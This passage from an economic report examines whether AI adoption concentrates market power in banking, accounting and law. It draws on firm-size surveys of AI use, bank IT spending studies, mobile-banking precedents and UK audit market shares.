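The model's predictions for markups depend on why AI spreads. If AI itself becomes cheaper, adopters' costs fall and the average markup keeps rising, even after concentration has started to fall. If the fixed cost of adoption falls instead, the average markup rises and then falls along with concentration. Since markups rose with AI use in both periods, Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper AI has been the main driver. In that case, a client could have more firms competing for its work while each charged a higher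 markup.

Konishi's model produces the same rise and fall through diminishing returns to data. The rate at which new firms enter also rises and then falls. When many firms enter, the industry has more small, young firms, which makes the leaders' share relatively larger. The pattern is more plausible because two models produce it through different mechanisms, but neither model is evidence that it has happened.

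### Cheaper computing and processed data

The type of technology may affect concentration more than the number of firms that have adopted it. In the model of Mihet and colleagues, a firm learns from its raw data only if it has enough computing power to process them. Otherwise, extra data overload the firm and leave it worse off. Cheaper computing therefore favours firms with a lot of data, while data already processed by others help firms with less.

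They tested these predictions on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events. In 2006 Amazon launched Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and firms with a lot of data pulled further ahead. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It made raw data such as text much easier to process, and smaller firms that used little AI gained ground. An earlier version of the paper, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), describes this as a narrowing of the performance gap between AI leaders and laggards.

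The 2006 result complicates the argument that renting puts small firms on an equal footing. Any company could rent cloud computing in small amounts, so by Bessen's reasoning it should have given nobody an advantage, but large firms gained more because they had more data to process. Banks have such data in their transaction records, so cheaper computing may continue to favour large banks. A law firm works mainly with text, which a rented language model can already read, so a small practice probably gains more from the second effect.

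The evidence from these events has limits because both affected every industry at once, and much else changed in the following years, including a financial crisis soon after the first. Few companies outside the technology industry used transformers just after 2017, so other causes may explain some of the laggards' recovery. Still, a shift in favour of smaller firms after 2017 is consistent with the weaker link that Firooz and colleagues found after 2019.

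### Private firms missing from the AI data

A larger problem is that the studies linking AI to concentration, Babina et al. and Firooz et al., both use Compustat, a database of listed companies, which leaves out US law firms and the Big Four. The data could include a listed tax preparer such as H&R Block, but not Deloitte. Many banks are listed, but a large number of community banks are not.

Data that leave out private firms can miss a rise in concentration. Suppose an industry has five listed firms with sales of $8 billion each and sixty private firms with sales of $1 billion each. Each listed firm then wins $4 billion of business from the private ones. Each still has 20% of listed sales, so a study based on Compustat would show no change. But each firm's share of the whole market has risen from 8% to 12%, and the four-firm share from 32% to 48%. Conversely, if a private equity fund buys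 a listed company and takes it off the stock exchange, the remaining listed companies' market shares appear to rise even though no client has moved.

The same gap affects the earlier evidence that the largest companies are the first to adopt rented AI. *How Organizations Use AI* found that listed companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. These comparisons cover only fairly large companies. The relationship between size and adoption could be steeper, flatter or different in shape among small private firms.

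The sample is also small, with fewer than 90 industries from across the economy, so banking, law and accounting could supply at most a few observations. Industries that advertise more jobs get more weight. Even a precise estimate would therefore be an average across businesses such as shops, factories and software companies, where nobody needs a licence to compete and clients can usually switch suppliers more easily.

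The census records behind the older studies include private firms, but those studies stop in 2012 or 2013. The Economic Census covers years ending in 2 and 7, so the first one with generative AI in wide use will be for 2027. Until its results appear, researchers studying law and accounting have to use narrower sources, mainly rankings, surveys and what the firms choose to announce. Studies of bank technology have much better coverage because US regulators collect accounts from every insured bank, including the smallest.

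## Whether smaller professional firms are catching up in using AI

Surveys of AI use are more recent than the data on market shares, and they bear on the main disagreement, which is whether large or small firms will gain from AI. If small firms take up AI soon after large ones, the large firms' lead is temporary. "Using AI" can mean using it at all, using it in many parts of the business, using it for much of the firm's work, or producing more because of it. Large firms are well ahead in reporting some use, but it is much less clear that they use AI more deeply or get more out of it.

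### The latest figures by firm size

Over the winter of 2025–26, the US Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its biweekly survey of employers. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those contacted. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms, which together had 32% of employees, used AI in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI was between 50% and 60%.

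The weighted rate is higher because a few large firms employ most of the workforce. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's blog post, gives rates by firm size up to 4 October 2026, averaged over the bureau's six latest surveys.

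| Employees | Firms that used AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees, a range that includes many local law and accounting practices. Allen notes that younger firms, which are more likely to be small, actively use AI.

Until spring 2026, small firms were not catching up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that AI use rose between December and May only among firms with 20 or more staff. That changed over the summer. The rate for all firms rose from 19.5% in early May to 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's tabulation of every survey, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms with 50 or more employees are 5% of US firms, so even a ten-point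 rise in their rate would have added only half a point to the national rate. Nearly all of the increase must have come from smaller firms.

The smallest firms are still well behind. About 30% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by February 2026, while only 23.3% of firms with one to four employees did by October 2026. By a rough extrapolation from the recent national pace of about 0.7 percentage points a month, the smallest firms will reach 30% in the summer of 2027, about a year and a half after the largest. That lead in basic use would probably be too short to get many clients to switch after decades with the same law firm or auditor.

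In the United Kingdom, large firms pulled ahead in using AI between 2023 and 2025. *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) reports that use rose from under 20% to 44% among firms with at least 250 staff, while it reached 26% among firms with fewer than 50. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics put the rate at 49% for firms with at least 250 staff and 28% for those with fewer than ten. The two sources group small firms differently, so their figures don't show whether the gap has since widened.

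Larger firms may use AI more partly because they are better managed. Poquiz and Nguyen found that British firms that reviewed their processes, tracked targets and trained staff were more likely to use AI in 2023, although firms using AI were no more productive than others. A well-run small practice may therefore have less trouble adopting AI than would be expected for its size.

### What is missing for the professions

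Official surveys provide little information about small law and accounting firms. In early May 2026, about 34% of US finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 20% of all firms. Allen puts the share for professional services at about 33% at the end of 2025, but that category also includes advertising agencies, engineers and software companies, and the published data do not separate out lawyers or accountants.

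Britain's Office for National Statistics leaves finance and insurance out of its business survey, so the survey has no information on banks, according to its reply to a freedom of information request (ONS, 2026). It also declined to split its figures for solicitors and accountants by firm size, because the results might identify individual firms. The pattern across the whole economy is therefore only a rough guide to these sectors. Small professional firms may be quicker to adopt AI than small firms in general, since a chatbot can help more readily with a contract or a tax letter than with plumbing or shopkeeping.

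### What a yes/no answer hides

Large firms can be more likely to report using AI simply because they have more employees. This would happen if every employee in the country had a 2% chance of using AI in a given fortnight and a firm reported using it whenever anyone there did.

| Employees | Chance that at least one uses AI |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 250 | 99% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% |

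Staff at the large firms are no keener on AI than staff at the small ones, but the survey would show almost all of the large firms using it and very few of the small ones.

Respondents do not apply this rule strictly. In a survey of individuals that Allen cites, 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, so almost every firm with 250 staff must have had some users. Yet only about 40% of such firms answered yes a year later. The person filling in the form may not know whether colleagues use AI, or may count only the use that the firm has organised. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. Large firms' answers therefore leave out much unofficial use, which offsets some of the advantage they get from having more staff.

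Changes in the survey question also affect the comparison. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions". Rates across the size groups ranged from about 7% to 13% in September 2025, under the old wording, and from 21% to 41% a year later. The gap grew from about 6 points to 20, although the highest rate was still about 1.9 times the lowest. Some of this was real growth, but the broader question also gave firms with many departments more chances to say yes. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. This has had little visible effect so far, as the national rate was 24.6% before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys.

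Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI can also understate the large firms' lead, because they count a two-lawyer practice that asks a chatbot to tidy its letters the same as a bank that runs AI agents on every loan file. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, and found that fewer than half of the small firms had invested in AI by 2025. Those that had spent mainly on running costs such as software subscriptions, while large companies also paid for hardware and custom tools. If custom tools work much better than subscription software, adoption rates miss the most important part of the large firms' lead.

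The choice of sample can change the answer more than firm size does. Three British surveys in the first half of 2026 gave very different results:

- A government telephone survey of 3,503 businesses, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), found that 32% used AI, twice the rate of a year earlier, as Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported.
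- About half of small and medium-sized firms used AI in an online survey of 668 businesses by the British Chambers of Commerce, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*.
- In *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, which asked the decision-makers at such firms, only 21% used AI regularly.

A small practice that compares itself with one of these figures could conclude that it is far ahead or far behind.

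### How many functions AI reaches

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI had it in no more than three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of users, followed by strategy at 45% and IT at 41%. The survey counts a law firm that uses AI only to write its newsletter the same way as one that drafts contracts with AI, although using AI for the newsletter does not make legal work any cheaper. Workers' uses of generative AI are closer to professional work. In firms where staff use it, 85% use it for writing or editing and 47% for analysing documents.

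Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall once AI adoption passes about 15%. Whether the US has reached that turning point also depends on the survey question. The share of firms using AI in any business function has passed 15%, but on the older question about producing goods or services, fewer than 10% used it in September 2025. If AI affects market shares only when it lowers the cost of a firm's main product, the economy may have reached the turning point later than the broader measure suggests, or may not have reached it yet.

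Counting the business functions in which a firm uses AI is also an awkward way to compare firms of different sizes. One partner in a five-person accounting practice may use the same chatbot for marketing, strategy and IT, while a Big Four firm has a department for each, and each may buy its own system.

### How deeply firms use it

Small firms look much stronger when measured by how extensively they use AI, which ONS asked British businesses about in June 2026. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

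| | Under 10 staff | 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 28% | 49% |
| Users that describe their use as extensive | 17% | 9% |
| All firms with extensive use | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Large firms have no lead when only extensive use is counted. ONS treats these answers as early indications, and larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. "Extensive" may also mean less in a very small firm, where one enthusiastic employee can be a quarter of the staff.

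*How Organizations Use AI* uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which avoid the problem of self-reporting, to compare listed US companies that bought the product with those that did not. The median buyer had 2,934 employees and the median non-buyer 424. But per employee, larger buyers had fewer active users, sent fewer messages and generated less text. Messages per active user did not differ significantly with company size, so the gap seems to come from a smaller share of staff using the product rather than less use by each user.

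Use per employee matters more for costs than total use. A network with 10,000 regular users among 100,000 staff has far more experience with AI than a firm with 25 users among 50, but AI affects a much smaller share of its work. The study is weak evidence about small practices because it covers only listed companies. It also excludes companies that bought only OpenAI's other plans and counts customers of rival suppliers as non-buyers, so the size gap reflects purchases of a product designed for large organisations rather than overall AI use.

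Among companies that had the product by June 2025, the amount of text it produced roughly quadrupled by March 2026, so a firm that starts late has to catch up with firms whose use keeps growing. However, use accelerated in early 2026 among early and late buyers alike. This suggests the cause was something they all received at once, such as better models, rather than long experience, and a late starter would receive it too.

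Baslandze and colleagues found that small firms that invested in AI spent somewhat more per employee than large ones. This could mean that small firms use AI more intensively, or that they have fewer employees over whom to spread fixed costs.

### Whether output has risen

AI has had only small effects on output so far at firms of every size. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

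Baslandze and colleagues found that executives believed, on average, that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staffing that the executives attributed to AI implied a smaller gain, about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and about 0.4% elsewhere. The researchers think the extra revenue is probably still to come, and that some of the gain is in quality that sales figures do not yet capture.

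In the professions, part of the difference could also be going to clients. In the earlier contract-review example, AI halves the labour and competition cuts the price from $1,000 to $620. Each lawyer then completes twice as many reviews but brings in only 24% more revenue. Measuring output by revenue would miss most of the improvement. Counting completed reviews, tax returns or loan files would avoid this, but business surveys rarely include such counts.

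Firms that use AI in more functions report better performance, according to Bonney and colleagues. This is a correlation, and firms that are already doing well can better afford to experiment.

### What the next surveys could show

A narrowing gap between the shares of small and large firms that say they use AI will not be enough to show that small firms have caught up. Once most large firms say they use it, their share has little room to grow, so the gap will narrow as more small firms adopt AI, even if large firms are moving further ahead in how deeply they use it.

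The case that AI favors the largest firms would be stronger if they spread it across more functions while small firms stayed with one or two, and if extensive use became more common among large firms than small ones. Revenue per employee should then grow faster at the largest firms than at smaller adopters. In the 2010s, sales growth followed AI investment by two to three years, so the effect of tools that firms bought in 2025 and 2026 might not be visible until 2028.

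The case that small firms are catching up would be stronger if they reached each level of AI use less than 18 months after large firms and kept their lead in extensive use. Progress among firms with 5 to 19 employees would matter most, since they now have the lowest rates of use. Small firms' productivity would also have to rise as fast as that of large adopters, because a small firm that uses AI widely but earns nothing from it has not caught up commercially.

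If AI use and spending rise at firms of every size while revenue per employee and profits hardly move, AI suppliers and clients are more likely to be benefiting than the firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that the figure covers only businesses in the transaction records of the payments company Ramp. It also leaves out firms that rely on free tools, and counts a firm that pays for one subscription the same as one that spends millions.

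## Banking: mobile banking, technology budgets and AI

Banking is the easiest of the three professions to study, because US regulators' records cover even the smallest banks. Economists have used these records to find that mobile banking helped mid-sized banks most and left many community banks worse off. Mobile banking is the closest precedent for AI, although AI also changes work inside the bank that an app barely affects.

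### Consolidation before AI

From the Great Depression until the 1980s, US rules restricted where banks could expand, so the country had thousands of very small banks. Lawmakers relaxed the rules in the 1980s and 1990s, and banks such as Bank of America and Wells Fargo grew across state lines, according to SMU Cox's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking*. The number of US commercial banks has fallen from about 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 4,000 now.

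Deregulation makes it hard to see the effect of technology in national totals, because banks were buying computers and merging in the same years. Studies of mobile banking reduce this problem by comparing banks or counties that were under the same national rules but differed in their exposure to smartphones.

### Apps and mid-sized banks

Koont (2023), in *The Digital Banking Revolution*, recorded by hand which US commercial banks had a mobile app in each year from 2005 to 2019. Banks that launch apps may be better run, so comparing banks with and without apps could exaggerate the benefit. Koont therefore used a shift-share instrumental variable, which combines a change that affects all banks, here the arrival of mobile technology, with each bank's initial exposure to it.

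After launching an app, banks made loans in new areas without opening branches there. Banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets also grew faster. Koont found that larger banks have better digital services but worse branches, so a customer who wants both may do best with a mid-sized bank.

To estimate the industry-wide effect, Koont built a model in which customers choose between banks, and banks decide whether to offer an app, where to keep branches and which counties to serve. The model also includes non-bank lenders. Koont fitted it to the data and recalculated the market as if digital banking had never existed. The table shows the difference digital banking made.

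| | Effect of digital banking |
|---|---|
| National HHI for deposits | −6.9% |
| Banks serving an average local market | +8.2% |
| Branches per bank | −5.8% |
| Services provided by banks with $10–100 billion in assets | +29.0% |
| Customers' gain, beyond what they pay | +26.6% |
| Total bank profit | No change |

The 6.9% is relative to a hypothetical market without apps, so it does not mean that concentration fell by that much over time. Consolidation slowed as apps spread, but regulation also changed a great deal in those years. Profits rose at large and mid-sized banks but fell at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which Koont attributes to greater economies of scale. Much of the customers' gain went to large depositors and high-income mortgage borrowers.

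### Community banks without an app

Charlotte Haendler, the economist whose work SMU Cox describes, looked more closely at the smallest banks. She recorded when each US bank first offered a mobile app. Only the biggest banks had one in 2010, about three years after the first iPhone. About half had one by 2014 or 2015, and 80% did by 2019. Small community banks were the slowest to adopt them.

Haendler then used the spread of faster mobile networks, which reached some counties sooner than others between 2010 and 2019. A better signal makes banking apps more useful to everyone in a county, regardless of what the local banks have done. She found that when a county's signal improved, depositors moved from small banks without apps to larger banks that had them. The small banks closed branches and cut their lending to small businesses.

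Larger banks increased their small-business lending in some places, mostly where they had no branches, but not by enough to replace all the lending that was lost. Remote lenders lack the personal knowledge of borrowers that community bankers often have.

Phone companies choose where to upgrade their networks and may prefer growing counties, which could also attract larger banks for other reasons. Haendler controlled for other factors, but this explanation is hard to rule out completely.

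### How concentration fell while small banks shrank

The two studies are compatible because small banks hardly affect the national HHI. The table shows an invented country before and after apps spread.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four giant banks | 12% each | 11.25% each |
| Ten mid-sized banks | 2% each | 2.6% each |
| Thousands of small banks | 32% together | 29% together |
| HHI | 616 | 574 |

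The HHI falls by about 7%, close to Koont's estimate, while the small banks lose nearly a tenth of their deposits. The giants' smaller shares lower the index by 70 points, and the mid-sized banks' larger shares raise it by 28. The small banks contribute less than one point at either date. The fall in the HHI correctly indicates a more competitive market for many depositors, but it doesn't show that community banks are losing depositors.

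Customers can also have more choice even as local banks decline. In Koont's model, the average market has more banks because distant ones can now serve it through an app. A small business that depends on a banker who knows its owner may still have fewer suitable options.

Small banks were also slow to catch up. Twelve years after the first iPhone, a fifth of US banks still had no mobile app. The lag in basic AI use looks much shorter, perhaps a year and a half between the largest and smallest firms across the whole economy. But even a short lag could do lasting harm to a bank. In the model of Firooz and colleagues, late adopters win back the sales they lost, but a depositor who has moved a salary and a dozen regular payments to another bank has little reason to move them back.

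### Technology spending since 2001

Apps were a small part of what banks spent on technology. Banks do not have to report technology spending separately, so in *The Anatomy of Banks' IT Investments*, Modi, Pierri and colleagues searched the expense items in banks' regulatory accounts for words such as "software" and "internet". Measured this way, banks spent six times as much on IT in 2021 as in 2001, and three times as much as in 2011. Around 2011, large and small banks devoted similar shares of their expenses to IT. Large banks then increased their share much faster, which Modi and colleagues interpret as a sign of new economies of scale in using data.

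The measure is incomplete and excludes IT employees' wages. A bank describes only the three largest items in a miscellaneous expense category, and only those that make up at least a tenth of it. About 5% of banks listed an IT item in 2001 and an average of 15% a year did after 2010, so part of the sixfold rise may come from IT items growing large enough to be listed.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Investing in Lending Technology*, used a marketing company's data on 1,450 banks from 2010 to 2019 and found a similar gap, with IT spending rising steadily at large banks and hardly at all at the smallest. Their sample covers more than 80% of the industry's assets but fewer than one in ten of the banks with under $100 million in assets. Modi and colleagues warn that recent versions of such marketing data contain many estimated values. Still, the evidence that large banks pulled ahead is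 fairly convincing because the two sources agree despite having different weaknesses.

Competition from online lenders explains some of the increase. A study by He and colleagues examined seven states that approved the online lender Lending Club at different times after 2010. Banks in those states raised software spending by about 7%, but the increase came almost entirely from large banks. Modi and colleagues also found that banks facing more competition from online mortgage lenders spent more on IT. Smaller banks spent more if they were near universities with many science and engineering graduates, which suggests that small banks struggle to recruit technical staff from further away.

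Banks bought different technology depending on how they lent. Research by He and colleagues distinguishes hard information, such as credit scores, from soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of a business owner. When demand for mortgage refinancing rose, banks spent more on software, which processes hard information. When demand for small-business loans rose, they spent more on communication tools such as video conferencing, which help loan officers gather soft information and share it with colleagues. Smaller banks consistently spent a larger share of their IT budgets on communication than larger banks did.

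### Whether the spending raised profits

The Kansas City Fed reported in a March 2026 bulletin that IT and marketing's share of US banks' combined spending on staff, premises, IT and marketing rose from 4% in 2004 to 19% in 2025. It also estimated the effects over five years of a bank raising that share from 20% to 40%.

| | Without the increase | With the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 8.2% | 9.1% |
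| Yearly income from a typical deposit account | $184 | $194 at its peak, in year three |
| Loan default rate | 0.29% | 0.22% |

Return on equity, a bank's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital, stayed higher for all five years. These findings are associations, and good management may explain both the higher spending and the higher earnings. The fall in defaults suggests that technology helps banks choose or monitor borrowers. The extra deposit income means that customers earned less interest or paid higher fees, although they may have received better service.

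Modi and colleagues found something similar in lending. When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly raised interest rates, banks that spent heavily on IT raised loan rates more and cut lending less than other banks did. This fits the idea that their borrowers were less willing to switch lenders, so technology may add to a bank's market power even if its market share stays the same.

The Kansas City Fed's economists warned that most banks, especially smaller ones, cannot afford the upfront cost of building such systems. Small banks instead rely on outside vendors, which charge fees and allow little customisation. The economists think this puts small banks at a disadvantage and may add to the pressure to merge.

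### What the largest banks spend now

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, expects to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, 10% more than in 2025, according to its *2026 Company Update* (2026). That is about 19% of the $105 billion it expects to spend in total. If it spent the same share, a community bank with yearly expenses of $25 million would have less than $5 million for all its technology, from cash machines to cybersecurity.

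JPMorgan spends about $2 billion a year on AI, roughly a tenth of its technology budget, chief executive Jamie Dimon told Bloomberg in October 2025. The chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, attributed the budget's growth in 2026 to inflation, more expensive memory chips, higher business volumes and about $1.2 billion of extra spending on major projects. The bank doubled the number of AI uses in operation over a year, and generative AI accounts for a growing share of its AI activity. The bank is concentrating on customer service and software engineering. According to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*, about 150,000 employees, nearly half of the workforce, use its internal language model each week.

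Bank of America spends $14 billion a year on technology, of which more than $4.1 billion goes to new initiatives, including AI. Kell (2025), in *Bank of America prioritizes bigger AI initiatives*, reported that its spending on new technology had risen by 44% over ten years, or less than 4% a year. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so most of the increase was inflation. The bank's budget is far larger than a community bank's, but AI has not made it grow quickly.

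The largest banks believe that this spending will strengthen their position. In *Letter to Shareholders*, JPMorgan's chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), called the bank's data a competitive advantage and argued that its size, brand and customer relationships would extend its lead. Executives have an incentive to tell shareholders this, and the gains the bank has reported are more modest. It has identified savings of about $600 million in its technology budget, equal to about 0.6% of its total expenses, and only some of these savings come from AI. Elsewhere in the bank, the number of consumer accounts per operations employee rose by 6% in a year. Dimon has since said that the bank's investment in AI and the return on it are both hard to measure.

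In July JPMorgan said it was advising employees to think twice about using AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). Barnum also told investors that competition had grown stronger because the bank's rivals were less weak than before.

*The Innovation Tax* estimates the short-term effect of generative AI on bank profits by comparing banks that mentioned the technology in their financial filings with similar banks that did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Return on equity fell by 5.2 percentage points at smaller adopters and 1.3 points at larger ones. The paper had predicted a bigger fall at large banks, because they have more old systems to connect.

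The result is weak evidence, because it rests on only ten adopting banks, and a bank can mention AI in a filing without using it much. The paper also defines the smaller group inconsistently, as the bottom quarter of banks in one place and the bottom three-quarters in another. A fall of 5.2 points is more than half of the 8.2% return that the Kansas City Fed gives for an average bank, which seems too much for a few AI projects to cause. The period also included the regional bank failures of 2023, which could have hurt some adopters' profits regardless of AI.

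### AI use in small and large banks

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) represents state regulators. In its *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53% of respondents were piloting AI or using it in a limited way. Banks choose whether to answer, so the sample may lean towards the better organised ones. A bank running a single pilot also counts towards the 53%.

The gap looks much wider when bankers rate their own organisation's fluency in AI. In a survey described in American Banker's *Bankers say they're AI fluent, but measurement is 'ad hoc'*, 26% of respondents at banks with more than $100 billion in assets rated it high or very high, compared with 4% at banks with less than $10 billion. But few of these banks measure fluency, and several respondents admitted they were guessing. Bankers at large institutions may also feel more pressure to sound confident.

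A few banks own most of the banking industry's AI patents. Timmerman (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve, counted AI patents from 2000 to 2020 among organisations that also hold finance-related patents in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators*. AI patents were more concentrated among banks than among other financial companies or companies outside finance, whose HHIs were at least 79% lower. Timmerman concludes that the technological gap between large and small banks may be widening.

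Patents are a poor guide to who benefits from AI, however. A community bank can benefit from renting a good fraud detector without holding a patent, and many financial firms keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them. The figures also stop before generative AI. They are still useful evidence that few banks are large enough to build their own systems, which leaves the others dependent on suppliers.

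### Dependence on vendors

Community banks already rent much of their technology, and their bankers worry that AI will increase this dependence. In ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), most banks considered doing nothing about AI riskier than adopting it, because they feared losing expertise, relying more on vendors and falling behind competitors. The bankers reason that a bank whose staff never use AI cannot judge what a vendor is selling.

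Community banks still depend on vendors when they use AI, because vendors mostly supply it. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reports that community bank executives want regulators to set standards for vendors, because relying on vendors exposes the banks to more risk. Supervisors may apply lighter rules to smaller banks' own use of AI, as a Federal Reserve official proposed, according to ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026).

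How much a small bank saves by using AI depends partly on how many vendors it can choose from. Timmerman found that AI patents among companies outside finance, which include many potential vendors, are spread very unevenly, so banks may have few suppliers. A bank can use any of several language models to help with letters and policies, and competition keeps their prices low. But to review loans automatically, it has to connect the model to its customer records. If one vendor runs the system that holds those records, that vendor may be able to charge for access or favour its own AI product, and switching would be expensive for the bank. A small bank could then have the same model as its larger rivals but keep less of the benefit.

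### Technology as a reason to merge

Buyers and sellers both cite technology as a reason for merging. In KPMG's *2026 Banking Technology Survey* (2026), 33% of bank executives said technology drives their acquisition strategy, and another 44% called it one of several influences. About two-thirds look for data, analytics or AI capabilities when they consider a purchase. KPMG advises banks on both technology and mergers, and executives may prefer to describe a deal as a search for technology rather than a way to close branches. The answers are also weak evidence about purchases of community banks, since very few community banks have AI that a buyer would want.

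Sellers more often mention size. CSBS (2025) surveyed 268 community banks, of which 12% had received and seriously considered an acquisition offer, twice the share of a year earlier. Their main reason for considering it was that they could not achieve economies of scale. Nearly four in five respondents rated the cost of technology as an extremely or very important risk. These answers fit the earlier argument that a firm too small to recover a fixed cost has reason to sell, but the 12% is only about thirty banks in a self-selected sample. Banks may also have received more offers because buyers expected regulators to approve mergers more readily.

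The same survey gives some reason to doubt that the largest banks are taking most of community banks' business. Respondents named other community banks as their main competitors in seven of nine lines of business. In payment services, their main competitors were regional banks, and nonbanks without a local office had become the second most common. Bankers may notice nearby rivals more readily than a distant bank with a good app, but their answers suggest that small banks lose customers to several kinds of firm.

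### How AI differs from an app

An app mainly changes how customers reach their bank. AI can also reduce the work of assessing borrowers, complying with regulations and running the back office. Labour is still banks' largest expense, so AI could save them more than apps, and it could help small banks in a way that apps did not.

One example is the annual loan review, in which a bank re-examines the finances of its business borrowers. A community banker quoted in American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern* estimated that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work. Suppose a small bank reviews 500 loans a year at six hours each. AI would cut the 3,000 hours to between 300 and 600, and at $60 an hour the bank would save about $150,000. If the tool cost $50,000 a year, the savings would be three times its cost, so even a small bank would benefit.

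Turning those hours into lower costs is harder. If six loan officers share the reviews, each saves about a day a week, but the bank still pays six full salaries. It gains only if they use the time to win new customers or if it hires fewer people later. JPMorgan has thousands of employees doing similar tasks, so it can reduce their number as people leave. Its operations and support functions have already shrunk. Smaller banks show little sign of such savings. In a survey of 409 banks reported in Georgia CEO's *Bank Executives Cite Economy, Cybersecurity Risks as Top Concerns* (2026), 87% said their staffing had stayed the same or risen over the past three years.

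Compliance may offer small banks a larger relative gain, because part of its cost is the same for every bank. If compliance takes 8% of a community bank's expenses and 4% of a large bank's, and AI halves both, the small bank's disadvantage falls from four percentage points to two. Respondents to the 2025 CSBS survey attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs, and over a quarter of their consulting costs, to regulation. A bank that could use AI to do some of that work itself would also pay less to outside professionals.

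AI could hurt community banks most in lending. Their traditional advantage is soft information, which older software handled badly. For example, Koont estimates that digital banking cut banks' expected losses per dollar lent to high-income borrowers by 48%, but raised them by 119% for low-income borrowers, whom banks found harder to assess without personal contact. A language model can read a loan officer's notes, a business plan or years of emails, so it may make some soft information usable by a distant lender. If it does this well, a large bank could lend to a small-town business almost as safely as the local bank does, and the local bank would lose an advantage it kept through earlier waves of technology.

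The same tools would let a community bank examine its borrowers' documents more thoroughly, and its officers would still know things that nobody had written down. JPMorgan also continues to invest in personal contact. It planned to open more than 160 branches in over 30 states in 2026, some of them in rural areas, which would have it compete directly with more community banks whether or not AI improves its lending.

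## Accounting: AI, private equity and the Big Four

Accounting has no equivalent of the bank regulators' records, but listed companies disclose who audits them and what they pay. These disclosures show that the Big Four audit nearly all of the largest companies, as they did before AI, while other firms have taken over many smaller listed clients. Private equity is funding rapid consolidation among mid-tier firms, which rank just below the Big Four. The Big Four and mid-tier firms are both spending heavily on AI, but AI explains little of the change in market shares so far.

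### Audit shares by size of client

The best figures come from the United Kingdom, where the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors. Its *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) covers the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on London's main market, and public interest entities, a wider group that also includes smaller listed companies, banks and insurers.

| UK audits in 2024 | Big Four | Other firms |
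|---|---|---|
| FTSE 350, share of audits | 87% | 13% |
| FTSE 350, share of fees | 98% | 2% |
| Public interest entities, share of audits | 60% | 40% |
| Public interest entities, share of fees | 91% | 9% |

Firms outside the Big Four had only 22% of public-interest audits in 2020, and 6% of FTSE 350 audits. They have gained many clients but little revenue, because the new clients are small. FTSE 350 companies paid £1.37 billion for audits in 2024, and the average fee was about £4.4 million for a Big Four firm and about £600,000 for other firms.

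AI came too late to cause most of this shift. Other firms already had 39% of public-interest audits in 2023, when generative AI was new to most auditors, and they gained only one percentage point in 2024. The FRC (2025) credits its own efforts to help smaller firms, although it is not a neutral judge of its own policies.

The Big Four also gave up some clients on purpose. *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that they now audit 30 of the 100 largest companies on AIM, London's junior market, down from 49 three years ago. After heavy fines for poor audits, they dropped clients that were more likely to fail, and the rising cost of audits drove away others. AI could help the Big Four win back some of these clients by making careful audits cheaper, but they would still risk a fine when a client collapses.

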